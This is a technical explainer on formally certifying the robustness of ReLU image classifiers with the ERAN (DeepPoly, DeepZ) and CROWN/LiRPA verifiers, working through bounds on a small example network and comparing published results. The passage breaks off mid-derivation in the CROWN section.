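# Polyhedral and linear bounds for certifying neural networks: the ERAN and CROWN/LIRPA verifiers

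## What do these verifiers prove, and why must they approximate?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Since 2013 researchers have known that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give an image a different label. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. A verifier takes a network, an image and a limit on the size of the change, and tries to prove that no change within the limit alters the label. ERAN, from ETH Zurich, and the CROWN family, which grew out of several American universities and IBM, are two of the best-known groups of verifiers. Both enclose the nonlinear parts of the network between straight lines and use those lines to bound the network's output.

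### Local robustness

A feedforward ReLU network alternates affine layers with ReLUs (rectified linear units). An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. The ReLU then applies $\max(0, \cdot)$ to each component, so positive values pass unchanged and negative ones become 0. The last layer is affine only and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a single affine function and verification would be easy.

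Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced the DeepPoly method on a network small enough to check by hand:

$$x_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad x_4 = x_1 - x_2, \quad x_5 = \max(0, x_3), \quad x_6 = \max(0, x_4)$$
$$x_7 = x_5 + x_6, \quad x_8 = x_5 - x_6, \quad x_9 = \max(0, x_7), \quad x_{10} = \max(0, x_8)$$
$$x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1, \quad x_{12} = x_{10}$$

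The inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, like the pixels of a two-pixel image, and the class scores are $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$. At the input (0, 0) the scores are 1 and 0, so the label is the first class.

The usual region is an ℓ∞ ball, the set of all inputs whose coordinates each lie within ε of the original's. For an image, each pixel may get lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. In the small network, the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) is the square where both inputs lie in [−1, 1].

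A network is locally robust at an input if the label stays the same everywhere in the ball around it. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) states this as a minimisation problem. The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's. If the smallest margin over the ball is positive for every rival, no input in the ball can change the label. A ten-class classifier therefore needs nine minimisations per image. The small network has only one rival class, and the margin is $x_{11} - x_{12} = x_9 + 1$. Since $x_9$ is never negative, the smallest margin is 1, reached at (0, 0), so the network is robust on the whole square.

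Each proof is local, meaning that it covers only one image and one ε. It doesn't establish robustness for other images or show that the original label was right. So people usually run a verifier over a test set and report verified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

### Why testing cannot settle it, and why exact proof is hard

Testing every image in the ball is infeasible. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel gives $2^{784}$ images, as Singh and colleagues note. Attacks instead search for a misclassified image, typically by following the network's gradients towards a wrong label. A successful attack disproves robustness, but a failed one doesn't prove it, because a better attack may exist. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*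 (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists several published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

Let $r_0$ be the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. An attack that succeeds at distance $r$ shows that $r_0$ is at most $r$, while a verifier that proves robustness at radius $r$ shows that $r_0$ is at least $r$.

An exact answer is possible in principle. Fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off makes the network affine, and a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities) then efficiently finds the smallest margin for that pattern. But $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an exact solver that splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary. They argued that no method can avoid this exponential growth in general, because the problem is NP-complete. NP-complete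 problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

It is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the network's output for that input satisfies others. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that the original proof never bounded how many digits a solution might need, and that the part of the network meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. They fixed both problems and showed that the question is still NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

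Their construction is short enough to follow. It starts from 3-SAT, the classic NP-complete problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables so that every clause, an "or" of three variables or their negations, comes out true. Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ in [0, 1], and the network computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\max(0, \tfrac12 - x_i) + \max(0, x_i - \tfrac12)\right] - \sum_{j} \max(0, 1 - s_j)$$

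where $s_j$ adds up the three entries of clause $j$, counting $x_i$ for a variable and $1 - x_i$ for its negation. Each bracket equals the distance of $x_i$ from ½, so the first sum reaches $n/2$ only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts nothing only if every clause contains something true. So $y$ reaches $n/2$ exactly when the formula has a solution.

This is already a robustness question. The inputs fill a cube, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½, and $y$ never exceeds $n/2$. If the correct class has the constant score $n/2$ and its rival has the score $y$, the margin is positive throughout the ball exactly when the formula has no solution.

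Even approximating $r_0$ can be hard. For balls that limit the sum of all changes (the ℓ1 norm), Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the true $r_0$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. If P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time verifier for this norm must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks.

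These are worst-case results, so particular networks may be easier to verify. Reluplex proved useful properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Still, Weng and colleagues say that verifying one data point on a network with 300 hidden neurons can take a few hours, and image classifiers have many thousands of neurons.

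### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A sound verifier never claims to have proved a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Reluplex is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. In the worst case, it splits every ReLU into its on and off cases and solves a linear program for each combination.

An incomplete verifier settles for a lower bound on the margin, which is much cheaper than the exact minimum. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is zero or negative, the result is "unknown", since either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose to show that it is. ERAN can run in complete or incomplete mode, and ETH Zurich documents three outputs: "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" when the program has found a concrete adversarial example, and "Failed". A "Failed" is not evidence against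 the network. (Rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can undermine soundness too, which is a separate matter from these definitions.)

### Interval arithmetic and the x − x problem

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the computation with a lower and an upper limit. To add two intervals, it adds their lower limits and adds their upper limits. Subtracting $[c, d]$ from $[a, b]$ gives $[a - d, b - c]$, and a ReLU sets any negative limit to 0.

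The pre-activation bounds $[l, u]$ of a ReLU neuron are the limits on the value entering it. If $u \le 0$, the neuron is always off and outputs 0. If $l \ge 0$, it is always on and passes its input through. Neurons of both kinds are called stable, and a verifier can treat them exactly. All the difficulty comes from unstable neurons, which have $l < 0 < u$ and so may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

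On the small network, with both inputs in [−1, 1], the calculation runs as follows:

| Neurons | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, $x_4$ (unstable) | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| $x_7$ (stable) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| $x_8$ (unstable) | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| $x_{11} - x_{12}$ (margin) | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The lower bound on the margin is −1, so an interval verifier returns "unknown" for a network that is in fact robust.

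The simplest case of this failure is $x - x$. With $x$ in [−1, 1], the subtraction rule gives [−2, 2], although $x - x$ is always 0. The rule treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated quantities with the same limits. The same error affects the margin, where both scores contain $x_{10}$ but the interval calculation sets it to 0 in one and 2 in the other. It also occurs earlier, when the calculation allows $x_7$ to reach 4. That would require $x_5$ and $x_6$ both to be 2, and therefore $x_1 = 2$, which is outside the square.

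Verifiers can fix this by carrying expressions forward as well as numbers. The margin is then $(x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10}$, the $x_{10}$ cancels, and the bound $x_9 \ge 0$ is enough to finish the proof. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses the name LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis) for methods that do this systematically. For each output, these methods compute two linear functions of the input that bound it from below and above throughout the region. Linear functions can represent affine layers exactly, but they can only approximate an unstable ReLU because its graph has a kink.

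### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation is a set of simpler constraints that contains every value the true function can take. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gave the standard one for a ReLU with input $x$ in $[l, u]$ and output $y$:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}$$

These inequalities enclose a triangle in the $(x, y)$ plane with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The two lower edges are the ReLU's graph, and the upper edge joins the graph's end points. No smaller convex shape contains the graph on that interval. For $x_3$, with bounds [−2, 2], the upper bound is $x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1$.

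Anything a verifier proves for every point of the triangle also holds for the ReLU, so the relaxation is sound. It is incomplete because the triangle contains points that the network can never produce. At $x_3 = 0$ the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1.

The size of this error depends on the pre-activation bounds. The triangle's height at the kink is $-ul/(u - l)$, which is 1 for [−2, 2], 0.5 for [−1, 1] and about 0.1 for [−0.1, 2]. Loose bounds in an early layer produce large triangles, which loosen the bounds in every later layer. Ehlers takes the first bounds from interval arithmetic, then tightens each neuron's bounds by solving linear programs over all the triangles at once, and can repeat the process with the new bounds. Solving two linear programs per neuron takes a lot of computation for a large network. DeepPoly and CROWN avoid the solver by keeping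 only one lower line per unstable neuron, which lets them compute bounds by substitution.

### Where the two families come from

The ETH line comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs. It runs a program on a description of a whole set of values instead of on one value at a time. The abstract domain is the family of shapes available for describing that set. Intervals are usually too coarse, while general polyhedra are precise but can need exponentially many constraints. AI2, the first analyser of this kind for neural networks, used existing domains, including zonotopes (symmetric polyhedra that take little computation to propagate through affine layers). In 2018, DeepZ added special rules for applying ReLU, sigmoid and tanh to zonotopes. In 2019, DeepPoly introduced a new domain that combines intervals with a restricted kind of polyhedron. ERAN includes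 these methods and later refinements that use exact solvers or run on graphics processors.

The CROWN line of work began with the search for a certified lower bound on the distance $r_0$ that was quick to compute and close enough to the true value to be useful. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, computes such a bound by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. On small networks its bounds fell short of the exact distances from Reluplex by a factor of two to three, but it ran more than 10,000 times faster. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) then introduced CROWN, which generalizes Fast-Lin by letting the two lines have different slopes and also handles activations such as sigmoid and tanh. Its certified distances were up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. In 2020 Xu and colleagues released auto_LiRPA,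 which derives such bounds automatically for networks written in the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The α,β-CROWN verifier builds on that library and adds branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each one.

The names are easy to mix up, since some belong to methods and others to software:

| Name | Kind | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, DeepPoly | method | ways of bounding a network with zonotopes or restricted polyhedra |
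| ELINA | library | the numerical abstract domains on which ERAN runs |
| ERAN | tool | ETH's verifier, which offers DeepZ, DeepPoly and their refinements as options |
| LiRPA | class of methods | any computation of linear bounds on a network's outputs |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN | method | particular choices of lines within LiRPA |
| α-CROWN, β-CROWN | method | CROWN with optimised bounds; CROWN with constraints from case splits |
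| auto_LiRPA | library | software that computes these bounds for PyTorch networks |
| α,β-CROWN | method and tool | the combination of the two methods, and the verifier that runs it |

The names still overlap. The *Documentation for auto_LiRPA* has a single entry for "CROWN/DeepPoly", so a result labelled "DeepPoly" may come from ETH's code or from auto_LiRPA. A comparison of "ERAN" with "CROWN" means little without knowing which ERAN option was running, because ERAN is a tool with many settings and CROWN is one method.

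## How does ERAN's DeepPoly bound a ReLU network?

DeepPoly is the ERAN option that works most like CROWN. It goes through a network layer by layer and, for each neuron, stores a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound, and a constant lower and upper bound on the neuron's value. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation.

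### What DeepPoly stores

DeepPoly numbers the variables in the order in which the network computes them and treats each affine sum and each ReLU as a separate variable. That is why the small network has twelve. Each variable $x_i$ gets the constraints

$$a_i^{\le} \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; a_i^{\ge}, \qquad l_i \le x_i \le u_i$$

where $a_i^{\le}$ and $a_i^{\ge}$ are linear expressions, each a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that come before $x_i$. The numbers $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the concrete bounds. A constraint such as $x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1$ records how two neurons move together, which intervals cannot do.

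The linear constraints describe a polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy all of them. Singh and colleagues require every step of the analysis to keep this polyhedron within the concrete bounds. The rule for a ReLU can then use the stored lower and upper bounds on its input instead of solving an optimization problem over all the earlier constraints.

### Why each neuron gets only one line per side

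A general convex polyhedron can be defined by any number of linear inequalities, each involving any of the variables. Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017), in *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, call the domain of such polyhedra the most expressive numerical domain but also the most computationally demanding, with worst-case time and memory that grow exponentially. One cause is that programs often store a polyhedron's corners as well as its faces. A cube in $d$ dimensions has $2d$ faces but $2^d$ corners, so the ℓ∞ ball around an MNIST image has 1,568 faces and $2^{784}$ corners.

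"Fast Polyhedra Abstract Domain" (2017) made polyhedra practical for analyzing ordinary software, including Linux device drivers, by separating the variables into groups that don't interact. This separation probably helps little with a fully connected layer, because each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer.

DeepPoly instead caps the number of linear constraints at two per variable, which makes 24 for the small network. The cap rules out the triangle relaxation, because the triangle has two lower lines. Suppose DeepPoly kept both of them for $x_5$ and $x_6$. Then $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ would get a lower bound for each way of combining them:

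$$x_7 \ge 0, \qquad x_7 \ge x_3, \qquad x_7 \ge x_4, \qquad x_7 \ge x_3 + x_4$$

In general, a sum with $p$ positive and $n$ negative weights would have $2^p$ lower bounds and $2^n$ upper bounds. The number of upper bounds depends on the negative weights because subtracting a neuron's lower bound gives an upper bound. A neuron with positive weights on 50 unstable ReLUs would have about $10^{15}$ lower bounds, and the next layer would multiply that number again.

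### The ReLU rule

Let $y = \max(0, x)$ with $x$ in $[l, u]$. DeepPoly distinguishes three cases:

| Case | Lower line | Upper line | Concrete bounds of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always off, $u \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $[0, 0]$ |
| always on, $l \ge 0$ | $x$ | $x$ | $[l, u]$ |
| unstable, $l < 0 < u$ | $\alpha x$ | $u(x - l)/(u - l)$ | $[\alpha l, u]$ |

In the unstable case the upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

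Both linear bounds are sound. When $x$ is negative, the lower line $\alpha x$ is at most 0, which is the ReLU's output. When $x$ is positive, $\alpha x$ is at most $x$, which is again the output. The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph, and the graph of a convex function never rises above the segment joining two of its points.

DeepPoly uses only α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is $u(u - l)/2$ for α = 0 and $-l(u - l)/2$ for α = 1, so DeepPoly takes α = 0 when $u \le -l$ and α = 1 otherwise. A neuron whose input range is mostly negative therefore gets the lower bound $y \ge 0$, which is exact wherever the neuron is off, while one whose range is mostly positive gets $y \ge x$, which is exact wherever it is on.

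With α = 1, the stored lower bound is $l$, which is negative even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A lower bound of 0 would be correct for the network, but it would break the condition on the concrete bounds because the constraint $y \ge x$ still allows negative values.

The area rule is a heuristic applied to one neuron at a time. The smaller area is not guaranteed to give the better bound on the margin, so later methods choose α by optimisation. In ERAN's public repository, ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks*, the rule is on by default, but users can turn it off.

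### Affine layers and back-substitution

For an affine neuron such as $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$, DeepPoly uses the equation itself as both the lower and the upper linear bound, which loses no precision. The harder step is finding the neuron's concrete bounds.

Inserting the concrete bounds of $x_5$ and $x_6$ straight away would just be interval arithmetic. Back-substitution delays that step. It starts from the neuron's linear expression and replaces each variable by that variable's own linear bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. To find a lower bound on $v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, one step is

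$$v + \sum_j w_j x_j \;\ge\; v + \sum_j \left[\max(0, w_j)\, a_j^{\le} + \min(0, w_j)\, a_j^{\ge}\right]$$

For a lower bound on the sum, DeepPoly replaces each variable with its lower line if its weight is positive, since decreasing the variable decreases the sum, and with its upper line if its weight is negative, since increasing the variable decreases the sum. For an upper bound, it swaps the two lines.

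Each replacement can only lower the expression, so the final expression is still a valid lower bound. The process ends because every line refers only to earlier variables. When only inputs are left, DeepPoly substitutes their limits using the same sign rule and stores the result as $l$.

Collecting terms between the steps tightens the bounds because an input that occurs twice can cancel, as in the $x - x$ example.

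The tightest bound that the stored constraints allow is the solution of a linear program. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy, approximate way to solve that program and as the main bottleneck of the analysis. To save time, a user can stop the substitution before it reaches the input layer and insert the concrete bounds of the layer it has reached, or carry it back to the input for only some of the neurons. The bounds remain sound but usually get looser.

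*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of DeepPoly's affine and ReLU rules in twenty lines of a special-purpose language. It also describes a program that automatically checks whether such rules are sound for networks of any architecture. The program checks the mathematics but not ERAN's code.

### The small network, step by step

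With both inputs in [−1, 1], $x_3$ and $x_4$ have the same bounds as under interval arithmetic, [−2, 2], and both ReLUs are unstable. The two candidate areas are equal, at $2 \cdot 4/2 = 4$, and DeepPoly breaks the tie in favour of α = 0:

$$0 \le x_5 \le 0.5\,x_3 + 1, \qquad 0 \le x_6 \le 0.5\,x_4 + 1$$

The next neuron is $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$. Both weights are positive, so the upper bound uses both upper lines:

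$$x_7 \;\le\; 0.5\,x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 + 2 \;=\; 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel. Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At the input (1, 0), for example, $x_5$ and $x_6$ are both 1, but their upper lines both give 1.5. The lower bound on $x_7$ is 0.

For $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$ the weights have different signs. The upper bound takes the upper line of $x_5$ and the lower line of $x_6$, so that

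$$x_8 \;\le\; 0.5\,x_3 + 1 - 0 \;=\; 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 2$$

and the lower bound is −2 by the mirror-image calculation. Back-substitution gains nothing here, because the interval bounds were already exact.

The second ReLU layer has one neuron of each kind. Since $x_7$ is never negative, $x_9 = x_7$ exactly. Since $x_8$ ranges over [−2, 2], $x_{10}$ gets the same treatment as $x_5$. The complete analysis looks like this:

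| Variable | Lower line | Upper line | DeepPoly's bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| $x_5$ | $0$ | $0.5\,x_3 + 1$ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| $x_6$ | $0$ | $0.5\,x_4 + 1$ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| $x_7$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
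| $x_9$ | $x_7$ | $x_7$ | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| $x_{10}$ | $0$ | $0.5\,x_8 + 1$ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| $x_{11}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | $x_{10}$ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

These bounds on the scores don't yet prove robustness. The first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, so subtracting them shows only that the margin is at least −1, the same inconclusive bound that interval arithmetic gives.

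DeepPoly therefore adds one more affine variable for the margin, $x_{13} = x_{11} - x_{12}$, and bounds it by back-substitution like any other:

$$x_{13} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1 = x_7 + 1 = x_5 + x_6 + 1 \;\ge\; 1$$

The margin is at least 1, which proves the network robust on the whole square. Here the lower bound equals the true minimum, while the upper bound of 4 exceeds the true maximum of 3.

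The proof depended on how DeepPoly broke the tie for $x_5$ and $x_6$. Choosing α = 1 for both would leave the same area, but the lower bound on $x_7$ would be $x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1$, so $x_7$ would have bounds [−2, 3] and its ReLU would become unstable. The area rule would then also choose α = 1 for $x_9$. The margin's lower bound would be $2x_1 + 1$, which has a minimum of −1, so DeepPoly would return "unknown".

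### How DeepZ differs

Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built DeepZ on zonotopes in 2018. A zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns that range over [−1, 1]:

$$\hat{x} = c_0 + c_1 \epsilon_1 + c_2 \epsilon_2 + \dots + c_p \epsilon_p$$

The domain tracks dependence between neurons by letting them share noise symbols. In the small network, $x_1 = \epsilon_1$ and $x_2 = \epsilon_2$, so $x_3 = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ and $x_4 = \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$. Adding $x_3$ and $x_4$ gives $2\epsilon_1$ because the $\epsilon_2$ terms cancel. DeepZ handles affine layers exactly, and it needs no back-substitution because every expression is already written in terms of the noise symbols.

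An unstable ReLU adds a fresh noise symbol to stand for the error. Because a noise symbol moves the value up and down by the same amount everywhere, the upper and lower lines have to be parallel. DeepZ considers all parallel pairs that enclose the ReLU and takes the pair with the least area, which has the slope $u/(u - l)$:

$$\frac{u}{u - l}\,x \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(x - l)$$

The upper line is the same as DeepPoly's. The lower line runs through the origin with a slope strictly between 0 and 1, which DeepPoly's formula allows but its area rule never gives.

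The area between DeepZ's lines is $-lu$, exactly twice that of the triangle relaxation. DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's. For bounds of [−2, 2], DeepPoly and DeepZ both have area 4. For bounds of [−0.1, 2], the triangle has area 0.1, DeepPoly 0.105 and DeepZ 0.2. DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ is therefore proportionally largest on neurons that are nearly stable.

DeepZ also succeeds on the small network, but more narrowly. It represents $x_5$ as $0.5\,x_3 + 0.5 + 0.5\,\epsilon_3$ and $x_6$ in the same form with $\epsilon_4$, so $x_7 = x_1 + 1 + 0.5\,\epsilon_3 + 0.5\,\epsilon_4$. Because this ranges over [−1, 3], DeepZ must relax a ReLU that DeepPoly treats exactly. The resulting margin is [0.25, 4].

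A smaller area does not always mean a better bound. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, use a network with one neuron, $y = \max(0, x + w) + 1$, where $x$ lies in [−1, 1] and $w$ is a weight. For any $w$ between −1 and 1 the true minimum of $y$ is 1. The lower bounds from three methods are:

| $w$ | Intervals | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
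|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |

At $w = 0$, the area rule sets α = 0 and DeepPoly is exact. As soon as $w$ is positive, the rule switches to α = 1 and the bound drops almost to 0. DeepZ and even plain intervals then give tighter bounds, so DeepPoly doesn't dominate either method. A small change in the weights can also change DeepPoly's bound a lot.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) proved that the bounds from intervals and DeepZ always vary continuously with the weights. To measure how tight each method is in practice, they plotted the share of images it could certify against the size of the perturbation, using one normally trained MNIST network, and took the area under the curve. DeepPoly scored 3.36, DeepZ 3.00 and intervals 0.73, so the one-neuron example is a poor guide to typical performance.

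The jumps matter more when people use the verifier's bounds in the training loss to make a network easier to certify. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues got 86.8% certified robustness from interval training and only 70.2% from DeepPoly training. DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, yet training with them gave only 69.8%, so the jumps can't be the whole explanation. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that DeepZ's bounds depend on the weights in too complicated a way for gradient descent to work well.

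### How much DeepPoly proves

Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and kept those that each network classified correctly. They report the share of these images for which the verifier proved robustness. Verified accuracy would be lower because it counts misclassified images as failures.

The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units. Some were trained normally, and others were trained with a defence, either PGD, which uses adversarial examples, or DiffAI, which uses bounds from abstract interpretation.

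The first test compared four verifiers on the smallest MNIST network, using six values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03 and running each verifier on a single processor thread. AI2 was the slowest and proved the fewest properties. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same properties, as expected, because both enclose a ReLU between the same parallel lines, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin. DeepPoly proved the most properties and was the fastest.

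The remaining tests compared only DeepPoly and DeepZ. On fully connected ReLU networks DeepPoly had a clear lead:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, medium | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, big | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, big | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

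DeepPoly was also up to seven times faster on these CIFAR-10 networks, and its lead was even larger on sigmoid and tanh networks. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in two of the MNIST networks, and DeepPoly had fewer at every ε. This is expected, because tighter bounds in one layer make more ReLUs in the next layer stable.

Convolutional networks gave a more mixed picture. The ERAN repository lists these results for large networks with DiffAI training:

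| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
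| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

The times are averages per image. DeepPoly was three to ten times slower here than the zonotope code, which better exploited the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others. A later version of ERAN for graphics processors addresses the slowness.

At ε = 0.2 on ConvBig, DeepZ proved robustness for 79% of the images tested and DeepPoly for 78%. With at most 100 images in the test, the difference is probably a single image, but it still contradicts the DeepPoly paper's statement that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than its competitors on these benchmarks. The paper also reports that on a smaller MNIST convolutional network, DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly for every ε up to 0.10, then fell behind at 0.12, with 53% against DeepPoly's 70%. Results on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

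Every exception the paper reports is on a DiffAI network. DiffAI trains with zonotope bounds, and Jovanović and colleagues observed that the relaxation used in training usually gives the tightest bounds on the resulting network. This could plausibly explain the exceptions, though these papers include no direct test of it. DeepPoly outperforms DeepZ at larger ε, even on networks whose training favoured DeepZ.

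Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotation, which they believed nobody had done before for rotations that blend neighbouring pixels. They took an image of the digit 3 and let every pixel change by up to 0.001 before rotating it by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. DeepPoly's input region has to be a box, with one interval per pixel, and a single box around all the rotated images was too large for the proof to succeed. They therefore split the range of angles into 220 half-degree pieces, each with its own smaller box. To make each box tight, they divided its piece into 300 slices, bounded the pixels for each slice, and took the smallest box containing all those bounds. DeepPoly proved robustness for all 220 boxes, and the whole computation took about eight minutes.

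## How does CROWN compute its bounds, and is it the same method as DeepPoly?

For ReLU networks, CROWN and DeepPoly are the same method except in how they break ties. The two groups seem to have found it independently, since neither paper cites the other. The DeepPoly paper describes it as constraints attached to individual neurons, while the CROWN paper describes it as a matrix recursion that handles a whole layer at a time.

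### The theorem and the recursion

Write a network with $m$ affine layers as

$$y^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(y^{(k)}), \qquad z^{(0)} = x$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $f(x) = y^{(m)}$ is the vector of class scores. Suppose that every hidden neuron has pre-activation bounds and two lines that enclose its activation function between those bounds. Zhang and colleagues proved that two linear functions of the input then enclose each score:

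$$f_j^L(x) \;\le\; f_j(x) \;\le\; f_j^U(x) \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in the ball}$$

Nothing here is specific to ReLU. Any activation function will do if someone can supply the two lines.

The proof constructs the two functions, working backwards from the output. For a lower bound on the margin, let $A^{(m)}$ be the row vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that $A^{(m)} f(x)$ is the margin. Multiplying it by $W^{(m)}$ gives the coefficient of each neuron in the last hidden layer. As in DeepPoly's back-substitution, a negative coefficient selects the neuron's upper line and any other coefficient its lower line. One step back through the network is therefore

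$$A^{(k-1)} = A^{(k)}\, W^{(k)}\, D^{(k-1)}$$

where $D^{(k-1)}$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the chosen line for each neuron. A running constant $d$ collects the biases, $A^{(k)} b^{(k)}$, and the intercepts of the chosen lines, each multiplied by its neuron's coefficient. At the input, the lower bound is $w \cdot x + d$ with $w = A^{(1)} W^{(1)}$. For an upper bound, CROWN swaps the two lines.

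The paper's main formula bounds the two scores separately and then subtracts the bounds, so whatever the scores have in common doesn't cancel. A footnote recommends bounding their difference directly, as above.

To bound all the neurons of a layer, CROWN stacks one such row per neuron into a matrix. The signs of the coefficients differ from row to row, so each row needs its own $D$. CROWN repeats this for every hidden layer in turn, because the lines in each layer depend on that layer's pre-activation bounds. With $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the pass for the last layer takes $O(mn^3)$ time, and all the passes together take $O(m^2n^3)$. Singh and colleagues give DeepPoly's time per neuron as $O(mn^2)$, so its total over $mn$ neurons is also $O(m^2n^3)$.

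### From a linear function to a number

The remaining task is to minimise $w \cdot x + d$ over the ball. For a ball of radius ε around $x_0$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, write $x = x_0 + \varepsilon v$, where $v$ has norm at most 1. Then

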